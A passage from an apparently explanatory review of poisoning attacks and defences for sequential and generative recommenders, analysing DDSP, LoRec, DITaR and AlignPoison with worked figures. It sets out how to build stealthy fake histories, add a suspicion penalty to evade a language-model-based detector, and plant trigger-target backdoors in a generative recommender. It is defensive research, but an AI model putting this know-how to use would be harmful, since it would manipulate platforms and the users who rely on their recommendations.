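Zhao and colleagues argue that they can combine the losses this way, instead of solving the slower two-level problem, because their attack loss no longer conflicts with the recommendation loss. But in 2021 Huang and colleagues had already trained a surrogate on a recommendation loss plus an attack loss. They kept the recommendation loss so that the surrogate would still predict real users' preferences well, as a poisoned victim presumably would.

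### Writing a varied sequence

The surrogate generates fake histories from its own recommendations, one item at a time, much as the attacker built queries in 2021. A surrogate trained to favour the earphones would soon recommend them at every step, making the fake histories even more repetitive than those of the 2021 poisoning attack.

DDSP's published algorithm removes any item that is already in the history from the list of candidates, so the target can appear at most once per fake user. It then scores each possible extension of the history s:

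r(s) = (1 − λ) · (average relevance) + λ · (average distance)

Relevance is the surrogate's score for each item in the history, and distance is the gap between the vectors of each pair of items. The weight λ sets the balance. Suppose the history so far is a phone with a score of 2.0. A phone case scores 1.8 and lies at a distance of 0.4 from the phone, and a speaker scores 1.5 at a distance of 1.2:

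| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, case | 0.9 × 1.90 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.75 | 0.5 × 1.90 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.15 |
| Phone, speaker | 0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.70 | 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.48 |

The case scores higher when variety has little weight, and the speaker scores higher when it has more. Moderate values of λ worked best in the experiments. Too little variety limited the promotion, and too much filled the histories with items unrelated to the target.

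The simplest version, DDSP-G, is greedy and keeps only the best extension at each step. DDSP-B uses beam search, which keeps the best few histories and extends each one. A beam of two would keep both histories in the table, and the one with the lower score might still lead to a better complete history. After writing a sequence for every fake user, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the real and fake data with the combined loss, writes new sequences, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

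The attack loss affects the victim indirectly, through this loop. The loss makes the surrogate recommend the earphones to phone buyers, so the search tends to add the earphones to histories that contain phones, and the victim learns the same link from those histories. The algorithm doesn't require the target to appear in them. Unlike LOKI, which uses influence functions, it doesn't estimate how a given sequence would change a retrained model. Tang and colleagues criticised earlier attacks for calculating gradients as if the trained weights didn't depend on the fake data. DDSP avoids that error only because it doesn't calculate a gradient for the fake data.

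The distance term spreads out the items within one history but does not make fake users differ from each other. Huang and colleagues did address this by multiplying an item's chance of selection by a constant such as 0.9 each time their method chose it as filler, which spread the fillers across the whole group of fake users.

### The results

Zhao and colleagues tested DDSP on the filtered Amazon datasets Beauty, Sports and Outdoors, and Toys and Games. Fake users numbered 1% of the real ones. The surrogate was a SASRec model that had seen only 10% of the real interactions. Zhao and colleagues assume that an attacker may query the victim, but DDSP doesn't need to. In each test the attacker promoted a single unpopular item. These are its HR@10 values, averaged over five runs:

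| Dataset and victim | No attack | CLeaR | SSL-attack | DDSP-G | DDSP-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.0001 | 0.0351 | 0.0245 | 0.0404 | 0.0429 |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | about 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0267 | 0.0303 | 0.0317 |
| Sports, SASRec | 0.0003 | 0.0298 | 0.0287 | 0.0546 | 0.0594 |
| Sports, CL4SRec | 0.0006 | 0.0185 | 0.0327 | 0.0402 | 0.0407 |
| Toys, SASRec | 0.0002 | 0.0226 | 0.0430 | 0.0440 | 0.0466 |
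| Toys, CL4SRec | 0.0005 | 0.0197 | 0.0406 | 0.0402 | 0.0432 |

CLeaR, an attack designed for contrastive recommenders, ignores the order of items. SSL-attack, from 2023, generates fake shoppers with a GAN. Injecting random or popular items alongside the target never raised the target's HR@10 above 0.0009.

On the Beauty dataset, the attack raised the number of users with the target product in their SASRec top ten from about two to about 959. The scores appear to come from ranking the whole catalogue, since an accuracy of 0.077 is far too low for a test against 100 sampled items. If so, an obscure product ended up with about 50 times the exposure of an average Beauty product, which is a stronger result than many higher scores in earlier papers.

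DDSP-B has the highest HR@10 in all six rows, but SSL-attack beats both versions of DDSP on HR@20 for Toys, 0.0805 to 0.0730 on SASRec and 0.0727 to 0.0677 on CL4SRec. DDSP-B still has the higher NDCG@20 in both cases, because it put the target on fewer lists but nearer the top of them.

Each test also used only one target item, which is very few because some unpopular items may be much easier to promote than others. CL4SRec is a mild test of an unfamiliar victim because it is a transformer similar to SASRec with an added contrastive objective, although Zhao and colleagues call it structurally distinct from the surrogate. Even so, DDSP-B did worse on CL4SRec than on SASRec for all three datasets. Zhao and colleagues didn't try a recurrent victim such as GRU4Rec or NARM.

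They also tested the parts of the method separately. On Beauty with SASRec, the squared loss alone gave the target an HR@10 of 0.0303. Adding the contrastive term raised it to 0.0334, and adding the diversity search raised it to 0.0404. On Toys with SASRec, the full method appears to do worse than either reduced version, scoring 0.0402 against 0.0406 and 0.0410. This is probably a copying error, because the main results give 0.0440 for the same case and the other three scores match.

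Replacing the squared loss with the loss from *FedRecAttack*, which only requires the target to outrank the last item on the list, reduced both promotion and accuracy. A comparison with L_list or L_pair would have been more useful, because the gradient argument is against those losses.

### How much accuracy DDSP preserves

These are the victims' HR@10 values for the items that real users actually chose next:

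| Dataset and victim | No attack | Random items | CLeaR | SSL-attack | DDSP-G | DDSP-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.0770 | 0.0730 | 0.0727 | 0.0711 | 0.0744 | 0.0732 |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | 0.0756 | 0.0727 | 0.0724 | 0.0372 | 0.0742 | 0.0733 |
| Sports, SASRec | 0.0368 | 0.0350 | 0.0348 | 0.0359 | 0.0363 | 0.0355 |
| Sports, CL4SRec | 0.0369 | 0.0348 | 0.0365 | 0.0362 | 0.0368 | 0.0364 |
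| Toys, SASRec | 0.0833 | 0.0801 | 0.0813 | 0.0825 | 0.0825 | 0.0817 |
| Toys, CL4SRec | 0.0827 | 0.0798 | 0.0797 | 0.0797 | 0.0808 | 0.0800 |

On Beauty with SASRec, DDSP-B reduced the victim's accuracy by 4.9% and random injection reduced it by 5.2%. The difference is 0.0002, or between four and five users out of 22,363. DDSP-B's advantage over CLeaR in the same row is about 11 users. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the five runs varied, so differences this small may be noise.

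In every row, DDSP-B promotes the target more than DDSP-G but preserves less accuracy, so the paper's best promotion and accuracy results come from different versions of DDSP. SSL-attack did slightly less damage than DDSP-B to SASRec on both Sports and Toys.

DDSP's clearest advantage is on the Beauty dataset with CL4SRec, where SSL-attack halved the victim's accuracy. SSL-attack had no similar effect on the other two datasets, so this result may come from a failed run or a bad setting. Excluding Beauty with CL4SRec, SSL-attack reduced accuracy by 3.3% on average, DDSP-B by 3.0% and DDSP-G by 1.7%.

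Random injection reduced accuracy by an average of 4.5% across all six rows, more than either version of DDSP. It barely promoted the target, so competition between the target and the items users want can't explain the loss. Such competition also explains only a small part of DDSP-B's loss on Beauty. DDSP-B put the target into 4.29% of users' top tens, displacing one item from each. A typical place in the top ten holds the right item for about 0.77% of users, so the expected loss is 0.0429 × 0.0077, or about 0.0003. The measured loss was 0.0038.

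Most of the damage must have another cause, plausibly the incoherence of the fake data. A model trained on random sequences learns transitions between items that no real customer makes. DDSP generates its sequences from a model of real behaviour, which may protect accuracy more than the squared loss does. The accuracy loss from random injection is still surprisingly large, given Betello's 2024 finding that SASRec's accuracy stayed fairly steady with far more fake users.

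### Accuracy as a measure of stealth

Zhao and colleagues conclude that DDSP has the "strongest stealthiness" because it has the least effect on accuracy, but they didn't run any detector. Their only other evidence is a two-dimensional plot of ten Beauty users. These users stay close to both the target and the items they chose. The plot shows what the recommender learned about real users, but it doesn't show what the fake accounts look like.

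Other researchers apply stricter tests of stealth. *Spattack* (2025), which targets recommenders trained across users' devices, measures accuracy and also runs the attack against existing defences. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) trains classifiers to detect fake users, then measures the attack again after removing the accounts they flag. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on copying recommenders, ask whether polluted histories can be statistically distinguished from real ones. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with DDSP and reports both accuracy and detector tests.

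A drop in accuracy is a weak sign of this kind of attack. The operator has no clean model to compare with the poisoned one, and tastes and stock change between retrainings. A fall from 0.0770 to 0.0732 could easily pass as ordinary variation, but so could the falls caused by most of the rival attacks. An operator who tracked how often the site recommends each product would have a much better chance of noticing the attack, since one obscure product would have gone from appearing in about two recommendation lists to 959.

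The fake purchases might also stand out, as they might with CREAT. If every fake user on Beauty bought the target once, the target would gain 224 interactions, whereas an unpopular product may have as few as five.

How suspicious the individual accounts would look depends on their length, on which the paper is inconsistent. The published algorithm extends each fake history until it reaches the maximum length, and the experiments set that maximum to 50 items. The description of the experiments, however, gives each fake user the same average number of interactions as a real one, which works out at about nine on Beauty:

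| | Average length | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Items per fake user | About 9 | 50 |
| Fake interactions on Beauty | About 2,000 | 11,200 |
| Relative to real interactions | 1.0% | 5.6% |

The shorter length is more likely because it comes from the description of the experiments Zhao and colleagues ran, while 50 may only be the limit on how much history the models read. In a follow-up with the same lead author, *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also give fake users the average number of interactions, and choose each item so that the history resembles real behaviour. If DDSP's histories did run to 50 items, a simple check on the length of new accounts' histories could flag many of them, regardless of how the attack affected the recommender's accuracy.

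## Detecting and repairing poisoned sequence data, 2022 to 2026

A site's operator has a clear advantage over an attacker because it holds the whole log. It can compare new accounts with old ones, and this month's purchases with last month's. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 46 papers on defence in 2024, divide the methods into filtering, which removes suspicious data before training, and robust training, which tries to limit the harm from whatever remains. Both deal with fake data that has already reached the log, while query monitoring and watermarks apply earlier, when someone copies the model.

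### Signals in a sequence

An unordered profile shows which items an account chose, how many, and which other accounts chose them. An ordered list also shows the transitions between items, and timestamps add the time between clicks.

| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable transitions | Earphones straight after a garden hose | Shopping for presents, or a family sharing an account |
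| Repeated targets | Half of a 200-film history drawn from the same 25 films | Returning to a product page several times before buying |
| Abnormal length | 50 items on Amazon Beauty, where the average is nine | A heavy buyer |
| Similar accounts | Hundreds of new accounts that all chose one obscure item | A product launch or a discount |
| Timing | 50 clicks at exact two-second intervals | Software that loads pages automatically |

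To put a number on the first signal, the operator can average how surprising each step of a history is:

surprise = −1/(n − 1) · Σ ln p(x_{i+1} | x₁, …, x_i)

where n is the number of items and p is the probability a recommender gives to the next one. If a case follows a phone with probability 0.2 and a charger comes next with probability 0.1, the average is 1.96. A history in which every step has a probability of 0.0001 scores 9.2. But a model that has already trained on the fake sequences has learned that earphones follow hoses, and it will find them much less surprising. The operator should therefore score new histories with a model trained before they arrived. Such a model will also find every new product surprising.

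Counting transitions across accounts may work better. The filtered version of Beauty has about 176,000 transitions and 146 million possible pairs of items, so almost every pair is absent. If 224 fake users each put the target after one of the same ten products, those ten pairs appear about 22 times each on average. An operator could list the pairs that have grown fastest since the last training run and manually review the accounts behind them.

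### The time between clicks

Most published attacks choose the items and their order but not the times. Zhao and colleagues, for example, define a sequence as a chronological list of items without timestamps. A real attacker has to send each click at a specific time. If a script runs 200 new accounts on the same night, the operator may notice even when the items look natural. Yang and colleagues varied the timing of their fake visits in 2017 for this reason.

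Detectors for rating data have used timing for years. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) divides a rating history into time windows, measures how similar the windows are, and looks for attacks in the time differences and the number of profiles per window. This method should work best when the fake profiles arrive close together.

*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) detects fake accounts with a neural network that works on a graph of users, reviews and items. The detector also uses the text of the reviews and, through a small recurrent network, the gaps between each user's actions. Its F1 averaged 0.870 over four datasets and five kinds of attack. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. Against profiles written by a language-model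 agent, TH-GNN scored 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector.

Swarup and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 4.5% in that comparison. At 4.5%, an operator with 22,363 users, as in the Beauty dataset, would flag about 1,000 genuine users while looking for 224 fake ones. At the lowest rate of fraud they tested, five fake profiles per 1,000 genuine users, a 4.5% false-alarm rate would limit F1 to 0.18. The reported averages must therefore come from much lower false-alarm rates, from tests with many more fake users, or both. An operator would need to know the false-alarm rate at its own level of fraud.

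The value of the timing evidence also depends on how the experimenters assigned times to the fake profiles. The random and bandwagon rules determine which items to pick, but not when the interactions occur. If the experimenters injected the profiles in bursts, a detector that looks for bursts would find them easily.

Public datasets make it difficult to test timing-based detection fairly. *Time to Split* (2025) reports that the median gap between a user's actions is measured in days for Beauty and some other review datasets, but in seconds or minutes for the rest. Beauty therefore can't be used to test whether a click came too soon after the last one. In datasets with gaps of seconds, genuine users also act in bursts.

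An attacker could probably disguise the timing of fake clicks without losing much influence, either by adding random jitter that roughly keeps their order or by copying the gaps between clicks from real accounts. SASRec ignores these gaps altogether. *TimeMM* (2026) describes a recommender that does use timestamps. Shuffling the times within each user's history lowered its Recall@20 on a dataset of CDs from 0.1049 to 0.0869, but adding random jitter that roughly kept the order made little difference.

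The literature seems to contain no attacks on sequential recommenders that deliberately imitate human timing. The 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues preserves what they call a user's "temporal preferences", but their example is a liking for films from the 1990s. Realistic timing would slow an attacker down, since a history with gaps of several days takes weeks to build. An attacker who replaces items in a real history avoids this delay if the new items keep the old timestamps.

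### Training on altered histories

In *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tried to make a model less sensitive to a few wrong items. They assume an attacker who has the model's weights and changes a real user's history after training. The attacker picks the items with the steepest gradients and replaces at most two of them on MovieLens-1M, or one on other datasets. Each replacement must be similar to the original item, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. On MovieLens-1M with SASRec, the attack raised the average target's Recall@10 from 0.165 to 0.360.

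Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling, the first of two defences tested, replaces about half the items in each training history with random blends of similar items. A phone case might become 60% another case, 30% a screen protector and 10% a charger. The model learns to give much the same recommendation despite these replacements.

The second, adversarial training, looks for the most harmful blend. It describes each item by a list of weights η over the whole catalogue, with 1 for the item itself and 0 for everything else, and then takes three steps of the form

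η ← η + ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

After each step it sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. Suppose the catalogue contains only a case, a charger and a hose, and the loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0, 0.8). With ε = 0.1, the case changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.94, 0, 0.08), which becomes (0.92, 0, 0.08) after rescaling. The model then trains on both the original and altered histories.

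The attack raised the targets' NDCG@10 by an average of 0.091 on ordinary models and 0.055 after adversarial training, across four models and five datasets. Adversarial training removed 74% of the gain for the least popular third of items but only 27% for the most popular third. Accuracy changed little, with Recall@10 for users' real choices falling from 0.778 to 0.766 on NARM and rising from 0.761 to 0.771 on BERT4Rec. Neither defence flags users, so no honest user loses an account or a purchase record.

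Those results concern histories altered after training, and the evidence on poisoned training data is less encouraging. Su and colleagues tested the same adversarial training against CREAT, which poisons real users' training histories, and reported that it cut the target's HR@10 on NARM by 27%, to 0.0825. That implies an undefended score of 0.113, which doesn't match any of their main results. If the test used MovieLens-1M, where the undefended score was 0.143, the reduction was 42%. Even then, the target would appear nearly five times as often as it did with no attack.

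In *LoRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the defence against wholly fake users. On the Amazon Games reviews, a bandwagon attack put an average target into the top 50 for 0.90% of users without a defence and 1.17% with it. The defence also made this attack more effective on the other two datasets, though the results on one varied a great deal between runs. It helped in five of the ten combinations of dataset and attack and did harm in the other five. An older kind of adversarial training, which perturbs the model's weights instead of its inputs, helped in all ten, but sometimes by a negligible amount. This adversarial training also reduced the model's accuracy on clean news data by 9%.

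Zhang and colleagues explain that adversarial training prepares a model for changes that make its recommendations worse in general, while a seller who promotes one item may barely affect general accuracy. Also, a substituted item is an error in the model's input, whereas a fake user supplies wrong answers for the model to learn. Tolerance of odd inputs doesn't stop the model from learning those answers.

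### Giving suspicious users less weight

LoRec keeps every user in the log but uses a second model, the calibrator, to reduce how much suspicious users affect training. The calibrator trains alongside the recommender.

1. For each position in a user's history, the calibrator takes the item's vector and the recommender's prediction at that point. An attention layer condenses them into one vector for the user, and a small network turns this into p, an estimated probability of fraud.
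2. The calibrator learns from labelled examples. The defender generates bandwagon profiles equal to 10% of the real users and labels them fraudulent. Everyone already in the log counts as honest, including any undetected fakes.
3. Llama 2, a language model, receives the titles or categories of the items in each history and a request to assess how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec doesn't use a written verdict. It converts the model's output into a vector, and training pulls the calibrator's vector for that user towards it.

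The third step is meant to help with unfamiliar attacks. The calibrator learns only what bandwagon fraud looks like from bandwagon examples, whereas a language model encodes some general information about which products go together and how people shop. Another term in the loss is supposed to discourage extreme values of p, but the printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward them, probably because of a misprint.

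The calibrator then adjusts a running score ξ for each user. At each update, users with above-average p lose 1 point. The others share the same total between them, so if 200 out of 1,000 users are above average, the remaining 800 gain 0.25 each. A user's weight in the recommender's loss is σ(ξ) divided by its starting value, where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−ξ). If everyone starts at ξ = 2, five updates have these effects:

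| Updates with above-average p | Final ξ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 3.25 | 1.09 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 of 5 | −3 | 0.05 |

An honest user whom the calibrator misjudges once or twice can therefore recover. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest users gain weight on average and fake ones lose it, if the distributions of p in the two groups have certain shapes. The proof covers only averages, so an honest user with consistently unusual tastes could still be above the mean at every update and end up with the same weight as a fake account.

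The threshold is an average, so the method also gives some users less weight when the log is clean. If a fifth of the users on Games were above it, about 12,300 people would be affected, compared with 615 fake users in the experiments. They would still get recommendations, but the model would learn less from people like them. The paper gives no false-positive rate.

### How much LoRec reduced exposure

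The main experiments used a version of SASRec that builds item vectors from text. Fake users numbered 1% of the real ones and promoted five very unpopular items. The table shows the percentage of eligible users who had a target item in their top 50, averaged over the targets. MIND is a dataset of news reading, and Arts is another set of Amazon reviews.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Language model's vector only | LoRec |
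|---|---|---|---|
| Games, random items | 0.889 | 0.303 | 0.068 |
| Games, bandwagon | 0.904 | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| Games, Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.458 | 0.319 | 0.103 |
| Games, Tang and colleagues' attack | 0.858 | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| Arts, random items | 5.646 | 1.338 | 0.576 |
| Arts, bandwagon | 4.078 | 0.679 | 0.436 |
| Arts, Huang and colleagues' attack | 1.978 | 0.790 | 0.440 |
| MIND, random items | 0.215 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
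| MIND, bandwagon | 0.259 | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| MIND, Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

LoRec removed between 78% and 98% of the exposure. On Games, an item with average exposure would appear in 0.15% of top-50 lists. The bandwagon attack gave its targets about six times the average exposure, and LoRec reduced their exposure to below the average. The reduction was usually similar on other recommenders, but it fell to 50% in one test on FMLPRec, a model without attention or recurrence.

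The bandwagon rows are the least informative, because the calibrator had trained on bandwagon profiles. It also did well against the other attacks, which test whether it generalises. Without the language model, LoRec lost more of its protection against Huang and colleagues' attack than against the bandwagon attack, which fits the idea that general knowledge helps with unfamiliar fraud. Larger versions of Llama 2 also tended to protect better.

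All the attacks in the table come from research on recommenders that ignore order. The LoRec experiments do not include LOKI, the alternating sequences of 2021 or SSL-attack, and DDSP appeared later. The coherent histories that SSL-attack and DDSP generate should be harder for a language model to distinguish from real shopping.

LoRec barely changed accuracy. On clean MIND data, HR@10 for users' real choices was 11.29% without LoRec and 11.33% with it. Under the three attacks, it stayed between 11.18% and 11.29%. Recommendations could still have become worse for the minority of users whose data LoRec gave less weight, without much effect on the average. The paper doesn't report accuracy for those users separately.

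### Fake orders in real accounts

LoRec evaluates whole accounts, which makes sense if an account is entirely fake. *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses false purchases in the histories of real customers. A merchant might arrange these through malware or by paying customers to place orders.

Checking the account doesn't help much here, since the customer has a genuine purchase history and a working payment card. Deleting the account would throw away real purchases along with the false ones, and reducing its weight would make the real purchases count for less, so the defender has to judge each order separately.

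Qin and colleagues simulated three kinds of fake order by repeating one item over several positions, replacing an item with an unrelated one, or swapping two items that weren't next to each other. The fake orders replaced real ones, so every history kept its length. In the lighter setting, they altered the histories of 30% of users, or about 1,800 people on MovieLens-1M, compared with the 60 fake accounts in the 2021 poisoning attack. The fake orders made up 14% of interactions on MovieLens-1M and 12% on Beauty. For Yelp2018, a dataset of business reviews, the paper reports 43,165 fake orders as 13.18% of the total, but that count is only 1.3%.

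### Finding the harmful orders and unlearning them

The DITaR method first trains two models of every history. The collaborative model relies mainly on which items people choose together, and the semantic model on item descriptions, which Llama 2 converts into vectors. The two models should largely agree on a phone followed by a charger, but a garden hose between those items might not fit either model.

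Each order gets a score from four signals:

- the difference between the two models' vectors
- the difference between their predictions of the next item
- how unusual the item's popularity is
- how far the item breaks the local pattern of the sequence

DITaR weights and adds these signals, smooths the scores along the sequence, and treats an order as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold.

It then asks which suspicious orders actually harm the model, using the same tool with which LOKI estimated the effect of fake data. For a suspicious order i, the influence is

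Inf(i) = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i; θ)

where g is the average gradient on clean validation data and H is the Hessian. A positive value means that removing the order would lower the validation loss. DITaR corrects the model only for those orders and leaves the rest alone.

DITaR corrects the model by gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. Suppose a model has a single weight. Clean data would put it at 5, but a fake order with the value 9 has pulled it up to 5.4. If the loss is half the squared distance, the gradient on the fake order is 5.4 − 9 = −3.6. Ordinary training would subtract a multiple of this gradient, moving the weight towards 9. Gradient ascent adds the multiple instead, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight to 5.04. A second step would overshoot the clean value and reach 4.64. DITaR therefore follows each ascent step with a much smaller ordinary step on clean data, and uses validation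 performance to decide when to stop.

Both the influence estimate and the small corrective step need data the operator knows is clean. A shop that has just discovered fraud in a large share of its accounts may not have any unless it kept a log from before the fraud began.

### What the three datasets show

These are HR@10 scores for users' real choices, which Qin and colleagues ranked against a random sample of other items:

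| Dataset and model | Clean data | Retrained without the fake orders | DITaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.439 |
| MovieLens-1M, GRU4Rec | 0.429 | 0.421 | 0.437 |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 0.511 | 0.498 | 0.504 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.336 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Beauty, GRU4Rec | 0.316 | 0.309 | 0.307 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.360 | 0.346 | 0.352 |
| Yelp2018, SASRec | 0.516 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
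| Yelp2018, GRU4Rec | 0.519 | 0.455 | 0.507 |
| Yelp2018, BERT4Rec | 0.645 | 0.623 | 0.631 |

DITaR beat full retraining in eight of the nine cases and never fell more than 3% below the clean model. It needed five passes through the data, while retraining needed 100 to 180. That count appears to exclude training the two detection models and estimating the influences.

The table has no column for the poisoned model before correction, so it doesn't show how much damage needed repair. Most of the differences from retraining are also small, and each score averages only two runs. DITaR's slight lead over the clean model on MovieLens-1M might come from the extra tuning. Applying the same tuning to the clean model would have tested this.

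Qin and colleagues set a lenient threshold for DITaR's detector so that it would miss few fake orders. As a result, it wrongly flags many real ones, and it flags more orders in total than there are fakes. They plot these errors but don't report a rate. The influence estimate is meant to filter out the wrongly flagged orders, and without it HR@10 for SASRec on Beauty dropped from 0.336 to 0.324, below the score for simple retraining. But an honest purchase that is unusual enough can also have a harmful influence, and DITaR would then unlearn it.

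The researchers found that some fake orders do no harm, meaning that they don't lower accuracy. Swapping items improved accuracy, perhaps because it made the model less dependent on the exact order of items, while unrelated replacements consistently reduced it. None of the tests measured how often the model recommends a promoted item. An order that teaches the model to offer one brand of earphones to phone buyers might leave accuracy unchanged, in which case DITaR would keep it. The filter could let through attacks like CREAT and DDSP, which are designed to preserve accuracy.

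### Attackers who know the defence

None of these defences has been tested against an attack redesigned to evade it. The 2022 defence comes closest, because its attacker apparently had the defended model's own weights. But that attacker took only one gradient step, and several smaller steps might find better substitutes.

In the LoRec experiments, the attackers designed their fake users without considering the calibrator. A better-informed attacker could subtract a penalty for suspicion from the usual objective:

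best Z = arg max over Z of exposure(Z) − c · Σ p(z)

where p(z) is the estimated probability that fake user z is a fraud and c sets how much the attacker cares about detection. The attacker can't see the operator's values of p but could approximate them. LoRec's code and prompt are public, and anyone can download Llama 2. DDSP already scores every possible extension of a fake history for relevance and variety, so adding suspicion as a third term would be straightforward.

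An attacker trying to evade DITaR would choose item orders that fit both of DITaR's models, such as earphones after a phone instead of after a hose. CREAT would be a natural test because it keeps its altered histories close to the originals. The two papers appeared at the same conference, and neither tests the attack against the defense.

Evading detection should make an attack less effective, because the least suspicious sequences are probably not the ones that promote the target best. A defence that forced attackers to use five times as many accounts would be valuable even if it never caught one. To measure the loss in effectiveness, researchers would have to rerun an attack with different values of c and plot the target's remaining exposure.

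Attackers are also beginning to automate the adjustment. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use an AI agent to coordinate worker agents, which switch roles and adapt the campaign to different kinds of recommender. They report that the attack promoted targets better than earlier attacks on the same budget and made representative detectors less effective.

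## Attacks on generative and language-model recommenders, 2026

Most recommenders in earlier poisoning experiments score the items in a catalogue and recommend the highest-scoring ones. A generative recommender instead gives each item a short code and writes out the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. AlignPoison (2026) adds fake histories to the training data of a generative recommender. PUDA (2026) uses fake histories and a rewritten title to attack a language model that reads and writes item titles.

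### Turning an item into a code

Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, introduced these codes with a model called TIGER. They call the code a semantic ID because it comes from the item's description. A text encoder turns details such as the title, brand and category into a vector, and a second network compresses it to 32 numbers. A method called residual quantization then converts this vector into three tokens:

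1. Compare the vector with the 256 entries in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The number of the closest entry is the first token.
2. Subtract that entry from the vector. The closest match to the remainder in a second codebook gives the second token.
3. Subtract again, and find the third token in a third codebook.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the earphones' vector is (0.8, 0.3). The closest entry in the first codebook is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (−0.2, 0.3). The closest entry to that remainder in the second codebook is (−0.2, 0.2), which leaves (0, 0.1) for the third codebook to match.

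The first token of an item's code describes the item roughly and later tokens refine the description, so similar items tend to share their first tokens. In one of the datasets used to test AlignPoison, a digital caliper has the code (104, 186, 66) and a digital angle gauge has (104, 196, 253). Three codebooks allow 16.8 million codes, but two items can still get the same code, so TIGER adds a fourth token to tell them apart. Operators can also build the codes by clustering or by assigning items to the branches of a tree (*What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, 2026). In each case, a dictionary maps the generated code back to an item.

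Large platforms already use generative recommenders. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cites OneRec, used by Kuaishou, a video company with 400 million daily users. AlignPoison's victim model follows the recipe of the paper's own open-source version.

### Generating a recommendation

The model reads a history as one long string of tokens and generates three more. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

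p(item | history) = p(c₁ | history) · p(c₂ | history, c₁) · p(c₃ | history, c₁, c₂)

Beam search, which DDSP uses to write fake histories, here keeps the most probable partial codes after each token and drops the others. Suppose it keeps two:

| First token | Its probability | Best item that starts with it | Probability of the item's other tokens | Probability of the whole code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
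| 17 | 0.5 | Phone case | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 42 | 0.3 | Charger | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 88 | 0.2 | Earphones | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The earphones are the most probable item, but the search drops token 88 at the first step and can't return to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, measured how often TIGER loses good candidates this way. They took the items users chose next, kept those that a separate recommender also ranked highly, and checked whether TIGER could still return them. After the last semantic token, only 29.9% remained.

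To promote the earphones, an attacker therefore has to raise the probability of the first token enough to keep it among the candidates, and raise the probabilities of the later tokens too. A fake history that ends with the earphones makes all three tokens training targets. It should also somewhat promote other items whose codes start with 88.

MiniOneRec first learns to predict the tokens of the next item. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it generates 16 candidates for each history and receives a reward for the correct item, with larger penalties for the wrong items to which it assigned the highest probability. If the operator uses a poisoned log in both stages, both treat the attacker's target item as the correct next item for the fake histories.

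### A trigger before the target

Most of the attacks described earlier try to promote the target to everyone. AlignPoison, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, promotes it only to people who have just chosen a particular popular item, called the trigger. A seller of obscure earphones might want them to appear whenever someone has clicked on a bestselling phone case. Each fake history has the form

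prefix, trigger, target

where the prefix is one or two ordinary items, for example [phone, charger, phone case, earphones].

BadRec, an earlier attack on language-model recommenders, puts the trigger in an item's text instead. Its fake users click on random items or copy other users, and each then chooses an item whose text contains the trigger, according to *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025). AlignPoison's attacker can see the catalogue, submit any history to the recommender and read the list it returns, but can't edit any text or see the model's weights, the items' codes or real users' histories.

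Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of Amazon reviews, Industrial and Office, and on MicroLens, a dataset of short videos whose codes come from images, sound and text. They attacked a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained to generate codes. They took targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and gave each its own trigger from the 20 most popular items.

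Each test cut off a real history right after the trigger and checked whether the target appeared in the top K recommendations, once with the clean model and once with the poisoned one. The lift is the poisoned model's hit rate minus the clean model's, in percentage points. For example, if the clean model shows the target to 1% of these users and the poisoned model shows it to 38%, the lift is 37 points. All lifts below are for the top ten unless stated otherwise.

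In a warm-up experiment, the prefixes were random and 1% of the training histories were fake:

| Dataset | Random items, then target | Random items, then trigger, then target |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Office | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| MicroLens | 1.3 | 9.8 |

Adding the target to a few hundred random histories had almost no effect, but putting the trigger just before the target made the target a common recommendation after that trigger.

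### The missing control

It is tempting to read this as proof that the model learned the step from the trigger to the target. But the second column of results differs from the first in two ways, because its histories contain the trigger and also place it right next to the target. To separate the two, an experimenter would need histories with the same items in another order:

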